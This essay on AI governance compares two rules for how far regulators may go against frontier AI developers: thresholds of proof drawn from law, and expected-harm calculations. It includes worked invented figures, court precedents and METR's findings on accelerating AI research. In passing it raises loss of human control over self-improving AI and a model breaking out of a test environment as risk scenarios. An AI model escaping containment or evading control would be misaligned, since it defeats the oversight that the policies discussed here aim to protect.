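# Matching restrictions on AI developers to the strength of the evidence or to the size of the possible harm

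## The two rules and the cases in which they disagree

Governments that regulate companies developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can choose measures ranging from a letter asking for information to an order to stop training a model. They usually have to choose before they know whether a company's work is dangerous, so they need a rule for how far to go. One rule ties each measure to a level of proof, as courts do, so the danger must be more probable before officials may use a harsher measure. Under the other rule, officials multiply the probability of a harm by its size and compare the result with the cost of the measure, so even an improbable harm can justify a harsh measure if the harm would be very large. The two rules often agree, but when they disagree, officials following one might do nothing while officials following the other might halt a company's research.

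Decisions of this kind became practical in 2026. Suppose officials receive data suggesting that AI systems are speeding up AI research at one frontier developer ("acceleration evidence"). A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, and laws usually identify it by computing power or spending. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of the research, the research produces better AI systems, and these do the next round faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider whether such a loop could compress years of progress into months or less, and how great the risk is that people would lose control of the resulting systems. Officials would have to work with uncertain data. When the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the AI company Anthropic, it estimated that capabilities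 were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version had several plausible readings, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An official who receives such a report has to choose a measure or choose to take none.

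### A ladder of four measures

Four measures are enough to compare the rules. Ranked from mild to severe they form a ladder, and each measure is a rung:

1. An information request. The developer must tell officials, for instance, what fraction of its research contributions AI systems produce and how quickly its algorithms are becoming more efficient.
2. An outside audit. Independent auditors or government evaluators test AI systems before the developer puts them to work internally, or take up a post inside the company and watch its research.
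3. A deployment restriction. The developer may use a system, in its own laboratories as well as in products, only on conditions such as close monitoring of the automated research.
4. A training suspension. The developer must stop training new models until officials lift the order.

Chan and colleagues propose measures close to all four. Their nearest equivalent to the top rung is an option to pause particular research workloads in data centres, which is much narrower than a company-wide stop.

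The rungs differ in intrusiveness, meaning how much money, time, secrecy and freedom to act the developer and others lose. A request for information costs little money but can expose secrets. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. A suspension delays the developer's work and deprives everyone else of whatever the delayed models would have done for them, including medical treatments. Chan and colleagues add that a government with badly designed powers could use them to slow every company except a favoured one, a political harm that is harder to measure.

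Stakes are the size of the harm if the feared outcome happens, regardless of its probability. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10% chance of losing $100 billion and a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion give an expected harm of $110 billion, $100 billion of which comes from the less likely outcome.

The evidence rule gives each rung of the ladder an evidentiary threshold, the level of proof that officials must reach before they may use the rung. A legislature or regulator sets this threshold in advance. When the law contains such a threshold, lawyers call it a standard of proof; "reasonable suspicion" and "clear and convincing evidence" are two examples. The stakes rule gives each rung an expected-harm threshold, the level of expected harm above which officials may use the rung. A probable harm of moderate size can exceed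 this threshold, and so can an improbable harm of enormous size.

Both rules need a probability, and the result depends heavily on whether that is the probability of the harm or of a development that could lead to it. Officials can be nearly sure that AI is speeding up a company's research and still think a catastrophe unlikely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) took a similar view of the company's models of July 2026. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. If officials are 90% sure that research is accelerating, and believe that one such acceleration in fifty would end in disaster, the probability of disaster by that route is 1.8%. The 90% figure easily meets an evidentiary threshold of 50%, while the 1.8% figure falls far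 short, so a drafter who decides which proposition officials must prove has settled much of the outcome before choosing a percentage. In the comparison below, p is always the probability of the harm itself.

### Low probability and thin evidence

People who ask for stronger evidence may be asking for a higher estimated probability of harm. They may also be asking for more evidence behind the estimate, whatever the probability is.

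A probability estimate can be low whether the evidence behind it is strong or thin. In an invented example, a dam inspector has records of 5,000 dams of one design, 100 of which failed within thirty years, and so estimates a 2% chance that the next such dam will fail. An official who is asked how likely automated AI research is to end in catastrophe thinks for a minute and also answers 2%. If one more dam failed, the inspector's estimate would rise only to about 2.02%. The official's evidence is so thin that one leaked memo could move the estimate to 20% or 0.1%.

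The inspector has a greater weight of evidence, which is the amount of good evidence a probability rests on, as distinct from how high the probability is. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, defines the weight of an argument as the quantity of relevant evidence in its premises. The idea comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes* that new evidence sometimes lowers the probability of a conclusion, "but it will always increase its 'weight'". An audit that turned up nothing alarming would therefore lower the probability of harm, and the lower figure would be better supported than the higher one had been.

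A high probability can also rest on thin evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a standard example from the philosophy of law. A bus hits a colour-blind woman, who cannot tell which company it belongs to. Nobody else saw the accident, but one company owns 80% of the buses in town. The probability that its bus hit her is 80%, well above the 50% that a civil claim normally needs, yet most people think she should not win on that figure alone. Some theorists say a court should lower the probability when the evidence is suspiciously thin. Others would leave the probability unchanged and separately require the evidence to be reasonably complete.

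Some laws impose the two requirements separately. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025), which discusses sanctions that courts impose on people for what they may do in future, cites commitment laws under which a court must find beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is likely to do substantial harm. "Likely" sets the probability, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" sets how sure the court must be of it. Under one proposal for expressing this statistically, a court using a particular risk-assessment method would need a predicted risk of at least 65% to be 90% confident that a person's true risk exceeded 50%. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin has called such two-part standards a possible "sleight of hand", because "beyond a reasonable doubt" applies only to the confidence, and the risk itself can still be modest.

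That complaint would apply to a badly drafted AI law. Two statutes that sound about equally strict could treat the same 2% estimate of catastrophe differently. If the law allowed a suspension on "clear evidence of a catastrophic risk", officials might be able to act on an estimate as well founded as the dam inspector's, but not on the one-minute guess. If it required the catastrophe to be more likely than not, they could act on neither.

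Doubt about a probability is as good a reason to raise it as to lower it, a point that Jellema takes from the philosophical literature, so thin evidence is not in general a reason to lower the estimate. Thin evidence is a reason to gather more, which is largely what the two lower rungs are for. It can also be a reason for an evidence floor, a minimum of evidence below which the law bars a measure whatever the stakes. How a rule treats thin evidence matters a lot for AI research that speeds itself up, because there is little evidence about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes empirical understanding of these feedback loops as minimal, and says that policymakers risk either underestimating fast-emerging capabilities or overreacting to advances that may have little practical effect.

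### The expected-harm rule, step by step

The stakes rule can be written as a short calculation. Let H be the stakes and p the probability of the harm. Let C_r be the total cost of rung r, with everything that makes it intrusive converted into money, and let e_r be the share of the harm that rung r averts. Doing nothing costs nothing and averts nothing. If officials stop at rung r, the total loss they should expect is

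C_r + (1 − e_r) × p × H

which is the cost of the measure plus the part of the expected harm that it fails to prevent. The rule selects the rung with the smallest total. Going up to rung r from the rung below adds C_r − C_(r−1) to the cost and removes (e_r − e_(r−1)) × p × H of expected harm, so the step is worth taking when

p > (C_r − C_(r−1)) / ((e_r − e_(r−1)) × H)

Each restriction has to be judged against the next milder one. A suspension, for example, is justified over a deployment restriction only if the additional harm it would avert outweighs the additional burden it would impose.

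The figures in the next table are invented to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates of what any real measure would cost or achieve. The fourth column gives the expected-harm threshold, which is the extra cost of the step divided by the extra share of harm that it averts. The last three columns give the probability that the rule requires at three different stakes, which is the threshold divided by the stake.

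| Rung | Total cost | Share of harm averted | Expected-harm threshold | Required p if H is $100 billion | Required p if H is $1 trillion | Required p if H is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | $0.01 billion | 5% | $0.2 billion | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| Outside audit | $0.1 billion | 10% | $1.8 billion | 1.8% | 0.18% | 0.0018% |
| Deployment restriction | $5 billion | 25% | $32.7 billion | 33% | 3.3% | 0.033% |
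| Training suspension | $50 billion | 50% | $180 billion | never | 18% | 0.18% |

The entry for a suspension at $1 trillion is 18%. Suspending training costs $45 billion more than restricting deployment ($50 billion less $5 billion) and averts a further 25% of the harm, which would be worth $250 billion if the harm were certain to happen. Dividing 45 by 250 gives 18%, the probability of harm required to justify the suspension. With stakes of $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world's annual output, the further 25% is worth $25 trillion, and the required probability falls to 0.18%. With stakes of $100 billion, it rises to 180%, which is impossible, so the rule never justifies a suspension over a harm of that size, even a certain one. On these figures, the stakes must exceed $180 billion before a suspension can be worth more than its extra cost.

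An information request averts no harm by itself, so its 5% represents the effect of what officials would do with the answers. Much of the audit's 10% likewise represents the effect of what they would do with its findings.

Climbing one rung at a time also works only if the required probability rises with each rung, as it does here. If a deployment restriction cost nearly as much as a suspension and averted much less harm, the required probability could be higher for the restriction than for the suspension. The restriction would then never be the best choice, whatever the probability, and officials would have to compare the suspension directly with the audit.

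The figures for the share of harm averted deserve more suspicion than the cost figures. If rival companies carry on while one developer is suspended, the suspension might avert 30% of the harm rather than the 50% in the table. Moving from a restriction to a suspension would then avert only another 5 percentage points of the harm, and at stakes of $1 trillion the required probability would rise from 18% to 90%. People who seem to disagree about how dangerous a developer is may therefore disagree about whether stopping it would help.

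### Three cases

In this example, the evidence rule permits an information request at a 5% probability of harm, an audit at 20%, a deployment restriction at 50% and a training suspension at 75%. These thresholds are also invented, and they stay the same however large the possible harm is. The rule permits measures but does not require them, so the comparison assumes that officials take the strictest measure permitted.

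| Probability of harm | Stakes | Expected harm | Evidence rule | Stakes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 trillion | $2 trillion | Nothing | Training suspension |
| 60% | $100 billion | $60 billion | Deployment restriction | Deployment restriction |
| 80% | $100 billion | $80 billion | Training suspension | Deployment restriction |

When the probability of harm is 2% and the harm would be $100 trillion, the two rules disagree as much as the ladder allows. The probability is below the lowest evidentiary threshold, so under the evidence rule officials may not even send the developer a letter. Under the stakes rule they would suspend training, since that would cut expected harm by $1 trillion at a cost of $50 billion. Suspension would still be justified under this rule if it averted only 30% of the harm, because the required probability would then be 0.9%, still below 2%.

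People's reactions to this case probably depend on which kind of 2% they have in mind. A rule that forbids officials to ask a question looks absurd if the 2% is like the dam inspector's, and a rule that shuts down a company's training looks reckless if the 2% is a one-minute guess. Neither rule as stated distinguishes between the two, because both depend only on p and not on its weight.

At 60% and $100 billion, both rules lead officials to restrict deployment, but for different reasons. Under the evidence rule, they restrict it because 60% lies between 50% and 75%. Under the stakes rule, they restrict it because a restriction averts $15 billion of expected harm at a cost of $5 billion, while a suspension would avert $30 billion at a cost of $50 billion. Stronger evidence would lead to a stricter measure under the evidence rule but not under the stakes rule.

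If the probability rises to 80%, the evidence rule allows a suspension but the stakes rule still does not, because averting half of an $80 billion expected harm is worth $40 billion and the suspension costs $50 billion. So the stakes rule is sometimes the milder of the two, which is easy to overlook when people discuss it only in connection with catastrophes. This disagreement is easier to resolve than the one at 2%, however, because officials under the evidence rule could consider the cost and choose not to suspend. At 2%, the evidence rule gives them no power to suspend, even if they judge that they should.

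### When the rules coincide

If everyone knows the stakes and they never change, the choice between the rules makes no practical difference. A legislature can divide each expected-harm threshold by H to get a probability for each rung, then write those probabilities into law as evidentiary thresholds. If H is $1 trillion, the thresholds would be 0.02%, 0.18%, 3.3% and 18%, and officials who followed them would always act as they would under the stakes rule.

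Legal theorists have derived standards of proof in this way for decades. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a conviction is justified when the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence exceeds the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. The required probability of guilt is therefore 90% if a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and 50% if the two are equally bad. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, likewise argues that judges should minimise expected loss, and derives from this how confident they must be to find someone guilty.

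The inequality for the ladder is the same formula written differently. At stakes of $1 trillion, suspending training needlessly costs $45 billion more than a restriction. Failing to suspend when the harm is coming forgoes $250 billion of protection and saves $45 billion, a net loss of $205 billion. The ratio of 45 to 205 is about 0.22, and odds of 0.22 to 1 correspond to a probability of 18%, the figure in the table.

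Anyone who sets an evidentiary threshold on grounds of cost also assumes a size of harm, whether or not they mean to, and that size can be calculated from the threshold. Given the invented costs, a 75% threshold for a suspension is correct if the harm is $240 billion, 50% for a restriction if it is about $65 billion, 20% for an audit if it is $9 billion, and 5% for an information request if it is $4 billion. No single size of harm makes all four thresholds correct. If the harm is $240 billion, officials should be able to request information at a probability of less than 0.1%. Someone defending the 5% threshold in that case would need a reason outside this calculation, such as a burden of official prying that the $0.01 billion cost leaves out.

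The two rules disagree when one threshold has to cover cases with different stakes. Jellema calculates thresholds for preventive detention, counting only the harm from each kind of mistake. If a few days in hospital would prevent a killing, Jellema treats failing to act as ten times as bad as acting needlessly, and the threshold is 9%. If two years of detention would prevent an assault that leaves the victim mostly unscathed, Jellema reverses the ratio, and the threshold is 91%. The same statutory wording could cover both cases. The required probabilities vary more on the AI ladder, by a factor of a thousand, because the stakes in the table vary by that factor.

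The two rules also give different answers when people agree on the probability of harm but not on its size. Suppose p is 2% and the invented costs are unchanged. Under the rule based on possible harm, an official who thinks the harm would be $50 billion should send an information request, and one who thinks it would be $1 trillion should order an audit. At $5 trillion the official should restrict deployment, and above $9 trillion, order a suspension. All four officials have read the same evidence and agree on the probability, so under the evidence rule they would all respond the same way, and at 2% they would take no action.

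More research will not necessarily settle such disputes. Jellema recounts a survey about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals, in which former patients and doctors weighed an unnecessary restraint against a failure to restrain someone who needed it. The median former patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures, while the median doctor thought one failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints. Under the formula for weighing mistakes, the patients' answer implies that staff should be more than 99% sure that restraint is needed before using it, and the doctors' answer implies a threshold of 12.5%. Developers and the people who fear their products could easily disagree as much, and about a harm that nobody has yet seen.

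Two attempts to write thresholds for AI use expected harm for some risks but not for AI research. One company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), apparently Google's, defines its warning levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by "additional expected harm at severe scale". Its first level for AI research doesn't mention harm and is reached when the company's AI has made progress accelerate substantially "from historical rates". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the same division. It converts companies' cyber thresholds into expected annual harm, using its own illustrative numbers, but for automated AI research it models no route to harm and tests whether a new model breaks the existing trend in progress. Officials can look for a break in a trend without agreeing on H, but if they found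 one, they would still have to decide which rung it warrants.

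## The case for a required level of proof at each step

Courts have long required stronger evidence for harsher measures. In the United States, police need only a little evidence to stop someone briefly. They need more to arrest them, and the state needs far more to imprison them. People who want AI regulators to work the same way argue that officials sometimes misjudge danger, and that companies need more protection from mistakes that would harm them more.

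### The legal ladder

A Cleveland detective watched two men walk past the same shop window repeatedly and suspected that they were planning a robbery. He had too little evidence to arrest them, but he patted them down and found guns. In Terry v. Ohio (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld the search because a brief stop and a pat-down intrude much less on a person than an arrest does. Officers who stop someone on this basis need reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts they can state and the inferences a sensible person would draw from them. A hunch is not enough, according to the Congressional Research Service.

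To arrest someone or search a house, police need probable cause, which means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime or that the search will turn up evidence of one. Despite the word "probable", courts do not require this belief to be more likely true than false. In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than false, a higher standard called "preponderance of the evidence".

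Confining someone requires stronger proof. In Addington v. Texas (1979), the state wanted to keep a man in a mental hospital indefinitely, and the Supreme Court held that it needed clear and convincing evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* defines this as "highly probable". The justices declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric judgments are so uncertain that a state might never meet that standard. The Court had already held in In re Winship (1970) that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt for criminal convictions, even when the accused is a twelve-year-old boy and the crime is stealing $112.

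The same evidence can therefore justify one measure and not another. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), gives the example of people acquitted of sexual assault in a criminal court and then held liable for it in a civil court. The criminal court could have imprisoned them, while the civil court can only make them pay compensation.

Christopher Slobogin, the legal scholar who complained about two-part standards, has turned the reasoning in Terry into the general principle that the more intrusive a search is, the stronger the state's justification for it should be. He uses the principle to criticise courts' decisions as well as to explain them. American courts have held that many kinds of surveillance are not "searches", so police can use them without any evidence. Slobogin's principle would require at least a modest justification for those too. Applied to AI developers, it would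 require officials to have some reason even for an information request, and a much stronger one for suspending training.

### How judges read the standards

Courts express these standards in words, and the Supreme Court has said that nobody can reduce probable cause to a percentage. Researchers have still asked judges for percentages. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the answers of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, who filled in a questionnaire at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

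| Standard of proof | What it permits | Judges' average | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop or pat-down | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | An arrest or search | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Civil liability | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Civil commitment | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90.1% | 7.0 |

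The averages rise in the expected order, and the highest, for reasonable doubt, hardly varies between surveys. It was 90.3% among the 195 federal judges whom the legal scholar McCauliff surveyed in 1982. Judges agree much less about reasonable suspicion, the lowest standard. McCauliff's judges put it at 30.9% on average, about 11 points lower than the later group did. Within the later group, answers of 20% and 65% would each be only about one standard deviation from the average. That group also put probable cause within 5 points of preponderance, although the law treats probable cause as clearly weaker.

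A regulator's request for information would fall under the lowest standard of proof, where judges get the least guidance from the wording. If Congress let officials question a developer on "reasonable suspicion" of danger, the outcome of a challenge could depend heavily on which judge heard it.

### Deriving a standard from the cost of mistakes

The method of weighing a wrongful conviction against a wrongful acquittal works for developers too. Let A be the cost of restricting a harmless developer and B the cost of leaving a dangerous one alone. If the developer is dangerous with probability p, the expected costs are (1 − p) × A for restricting it and p × B for leaving it alone. Restriction is the better choice once

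p > A / (A + B)

so the threshold is the cost of a wrongful restriction divided by the combined cost of the two mistakes. Two legal scholars worked this out independently in the late 1960s, as Jellema recounts. They started from the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. The civil standard of roughly 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

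The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of harms that a given standard of proof implies. The judges' average for reasonable doubt implies that a wrongful conviction is about nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Their average for clear and convincing evidence implies that confining someone needlessly is 2.8 times as bad as failing to confine someone who needs it. Their average for a brief stop implies that stopping the wrong person is 0.7 times as bad as failing to stop the right one.

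These ratios are less reliable than they look, because how bad a mistake is depends on what the correct decision would have achieved. In one of Jellema's examples, a wrongful conviction scores −10, a wrongful acquittal −1, a correct acquittal 0 and a correct conviction +1. A wrongful acquittal is then 2 points worse than a correct conviction, and a wrongful conviction is 10 points worse than a correct acquittal, so the threshold for convicting is 10/(10 + 2), or 83%. Even if a wrongful conviction stays ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, other reasonable scores for the correct outcomes give thresholds anywhere from 55% to 95%. This method therefore can't set a regulator's threshold to the nearest percentage point.

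A standard of proof is a calculation of the stakes that somebody has made once for a whole class of cases, and officials don't redo it for each one. A court uses the same standard for shoplifting as for murder. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a survey from around 1970 in which judges said how probable guilt would have to be before they would convict for each of 14 crimes, and their answers barely differed between crimes. Supporters of the evidence rule can therefore accept that harm matters. They oppose letting the officials who want to restrict a company also decide, case by case, how much harm they are preventing.

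In Re B (2008), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that the civil standard of proof is always "more likely than not", however grave the allegation. Some earlier judgments had suggested that a grave allegation needs stronger proof than an ordinary civil claim. In Re B, a teenage girl had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, the trial judge could not decide whether it had happened, and the answer affected what should happen to two younger children. Baroness Hale pointed out that the consequences are serious either way, since a court that wrongly finds abuse can break up a family and a court that wrongly finds none can leave a child in danger. A higher standard would have protected the accused adult but put the child at greater risk.

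Re B also distinguished past facts from predictions. In English child-protection cases, a court must first find that the alleged past facts are more likely than not to be true. It then needs to find only a real possibility of future harm, which means a possibility it cannot sensibly ignore given how grave the harm would be. A similar AI law would make officials prove that a developer's research had accelerated, or that its model had broken out of a test environment. They would then have to show that these facts made a catastrophe a real possibility, but not that one was likely. This would combine the two rules by setting a fixed threshold for proving past events and taking some account of the size of the possible harm when judging what might follow.

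### Kaplow's objection

The error-cost formula treats the cases that reach a court as fixed. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects that most law exists to influence what people do long before they reach a court. If courts convict or fine people on weaker evidence, more people considering something harmful will decide against it, but some people with harmless plans will also give them up for fear of being punished by mistake. The best threshold depends on how many people of each kind change their minds and on what society gains or loses when they do, which the ratio between the costs of the two courtroom errors doesn't measure.

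A stricter standard of proof can even increase the number of innocent people whom courts punish. When investigators start from a crime and look for the culprit, a standard that deters fewer criminals leads to more crimes and so more investigations, and investigators may accuse the wrong person in any of them. Kaplow concludes only that we cannot assume a higher standard protects the innocent.

Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct separately, and restrictions on AI developers are mostly of this kind. Officials who review a drug, a merger or a nuclear plant are deciding whether it may go ahead. The error-cost approach fits such decisions much better than it fits punishment for past conduct, but Kaplow adds that the required probability of harm should be very low where the harm would be great. For example, an examiner should be surer that a driver is safe before issuing a licence to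 carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary one.

This is partly an argument for the stakes rule. But the driving examiner does not estimate how much damage a particular applicant might do. Whoever designed the two licences, each with its own test, had already weighed the stakes. A legislature could do the same for AI, with one ladder for ordinary products and another with more lenient thresholds for systems that do AI research.

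The rate of false alarms also matters, especially if a law defines its threshold as a test result. Suppose an audit finds a certain warning sign in 80% of dangerous research projects and 10% of harmless ones (the numbers are invented). If 10 projects in 1,000 are dangerous, the audit will find the sign in 8 dangerous projects and 99 harmless ones, so a project with the sign has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous. If 500 in 1,000 are dangerous, that chance is 89%. Two regulators could therefore apply the same evidence requirement but act on very different probabilities without noticing.

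A power to suspend would also change how developers behave before any suspension, just as licensing leads companies to invest in the hope of approval. Kaplow would set the threshold in such cases by counting both the effects on earlier behaviour and the effects of the decision itself. A developer that expects a worrying measurement to lead to a suspension has a reason not to take the measurement. That favours a high threshold for suspensions, or at least a rule that gives companies credit for measuring.

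### Forecasts as grounds for limiting freedom

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply the demand for evidence to human extinction, the largest harm attributed to AI. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI development because of a forecast must therefore be able to explain the forecast to the people it restricts, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such explanation exists.

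Forecasters usually justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Forecasters can sometimes use a reliable theory instead, as physicists do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, but nobody has an equivalent model of technology and governance. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the specialists gave figures close to zero.

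A forecaster's track record can't show whether their estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. Telling them apart by their scores with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. Somebody who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore look like an excellent forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that selection bias pushes up the average estimate. Many AI researchers entered the field because they believe that AI can change the world, and people who already think extinction is likely may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

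Under the stakes rule, such numbers can lead to severe restrictions. On the invented ladder from the first section, even a 0.38% chance of a $100 trillion harm would justify a suspension. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. They put the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and don't ask for equal scrutiny of estimates that might be too low.

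Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against halting a company because a survey of experts produced a particular percentage, but it is weaker as support for the evidence rule. If nobody can justify any estimate of extinction risk, then no evidentiary threshold can ever be met, whether it is 75% or 5%, and a rule that appears to require evidence would in practice permit development indefinitely. A reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, since that claim also depends on a forecast.

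They do consider forecasts of AI milestones more reliable, because milestones come often enough for people to check who predicted them well. They would also support policies that help even if the extinction risk is negligible. Two years after their essay, METR estimated that one company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is a similarly measurable claim. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, but adds that officials can express uncertainty without asking experts for a probability.

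### Preparing now and restricting later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) say they think AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows which dangers it will bring. They therefore argue that governments should collect information and build expertise now, and hold back intrusive rules until the need for them becomes clear.

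Nearly all the measures they want immediately are on the two lowest rungs of the ladder or below them. Developers would report safety information to a government office, as they would have done under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped. Winter and Bullock describe that rule's burden as one email every few months from each of about five companies. Independent or government auditors would check whether companies' safety policies were adequate and whether the companies followed them. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection, and governments would pay enough to hire people who understand the technology. These measures take years to set up, so a government that waited for unmistakable danger would have to act without them.

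Winter and Bullock use the stakes rule to defend the public cost of all this. They argue that even if a given programme had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5% would justify the money many times over. They do not accept the same reasoning for restrictions on developers, where they ask for clearer evidence because a mistake could do damage rather than only waste money. A restriction can also cause a catastrophe, for example by delaying a system that would have prevented a pandemic, and it might shift research to authoritarian countries. They regard the balance between these dangers as unknown and rely on the historical observation that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

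They do not say how clear the need must be, or who decides. They also chose not to recommend broader emergency powers, because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. That concern is serious, but without those powers officials could have excellent information about a danger and no authority to stop it. Congress might be slow to grant new authority, since by their own count it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

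An if-then commitment, which the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky set out in 2024, is one way to settle in advance what counts as clear evidence. If a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, for instance, its developer would have to delay it until specified safeguards were ready. People who disagree about whether a capability will arrive in one year or twenty can still agree on what should happen when it does. Governments already use such protocols in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. Governments can also help produce the evidence that would trigger a commitment, by paying for tests before release, monitoring harms afterwards and protecting outside researchers from lawsuits.

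An if-then rule requires officials to prove that a model can do something, not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Testers can often establish a capability to a high standard, which answers much of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. But as with the audit's warning sign, many models might show a dangerous capability in testing and never harm anyone. How many false alarms to accept again depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger.

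### Testing the reasons for a fixed threshold

Supporters say that a fixed threshold lets a company predict what officials will do. The judges' answers suggest that words alone do not achieve this for the lower standards of proof, but numbers might do better. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 1985 experiment in which changing the legal definition of the burden of proof had no effect on mock jurors' verdicts, but jurors acquitted more often when the instructions raised the required certainty from 51% to 71% or 91%. However, a numerical threshold only helps if people can estimate the probability they must compare with it, and for AI catastrophes they mostly can't. Developers could plan more easily around an observable trigger, such as a test result or a measured rate of progress, than around a standard of proof stated in words or percentages.

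Fixed thresholds are also supposed to make officials treat companies equally. Kaplow thinks a demanding standard can be especially valuable where a government might use the law against its opponents, and notes that companies, like individuals, need this protection. Winter and Bullock accuse the US Department of War of using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against Anthropic because of positions the company took in a contract negotiation. Courts have since split over the government's designations of the company. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation, and in September an appeals court upheld another.

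But a threshold limits what officials do with a case, and they can still choose which cases to pursue. Kaplow observes that a government can concentrate its resources on a chosen target. If every company's records contain something suspicious, officials can meet a genuine standard of proof against whichever company they decide to examine. Routine reporting by all frontier developers would guard against this better than a low threshold for questioning one of them, because no developer would be singled out at the start.

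A better argument is that courts can check whether officials had the evidence that a law required. In 2004, for example, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. overturned a finding that a juvenile had committed robbery. The finding rested on one eyewitness, who had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority reasoned that hardly any judge would accept 80% as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The dissenting judge called such attempts at measurement "a search for fool's gold", but the question in dispute was at least clear to both sides. It's hard to imagine a court deciding in the same way whether the harm from a new AI system would be $1 trillion or $100 trillion.

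Courts do sometimes review judgments about harm. Before an American court issues a permanent injunction, the claimant must show an injury that money cannot repair, and the judge must weigh the hardship to each side. Judges can do this because the losses are usually familiar, such as lost sales or a demolished building. An evidentiary threshold helps a court more as the feared harm becomes less familiar.

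The last reason is that legislators who set a threshold in a quiet year protect companies from officials who have just read a frightening report. This is an advantage only if officials tend to overreact, and Winter and Bullock, who are wary of overregulation, give examples of underreaction. Some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 as less prevalent than flu. The International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. People seem to be bad at taking exponential growth seriously, and research that speeds itself up would grow that way. A threshold that filters out false alarms about such research would also delay the response to a real one.

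### Small and vast dangers

The obvious objection is that the same threshold applies to small dangers and vast ones. If suspending a developer's training requires a 75% probability of harm, officials need 75% whether they fear a costly computer failure or the end of civilisation. Supporters of the evidence rule have some good replies, but none fully answers the objection.

The law can set a different threshold for each class of cases, as it does for civil and criminal trials. Suppose that suspending a harmless developer costs $50 billion. If wrongly failing to suspend would also cost $50 billion, the error-cost formula gives a threshold of 50%. For a class of catastrophic dangers in which failing to suspend would cost $5 trillion, it gives about 1%. The threshold would then depend on the stakes, and officials still couldn't adjust it to suit a particular case. But they would have to show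 that a danger belonged in the catastrophic class, and everyone who wanted a suspension would have a reason to put it there. A 1% threshold also depends on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor find worthless.

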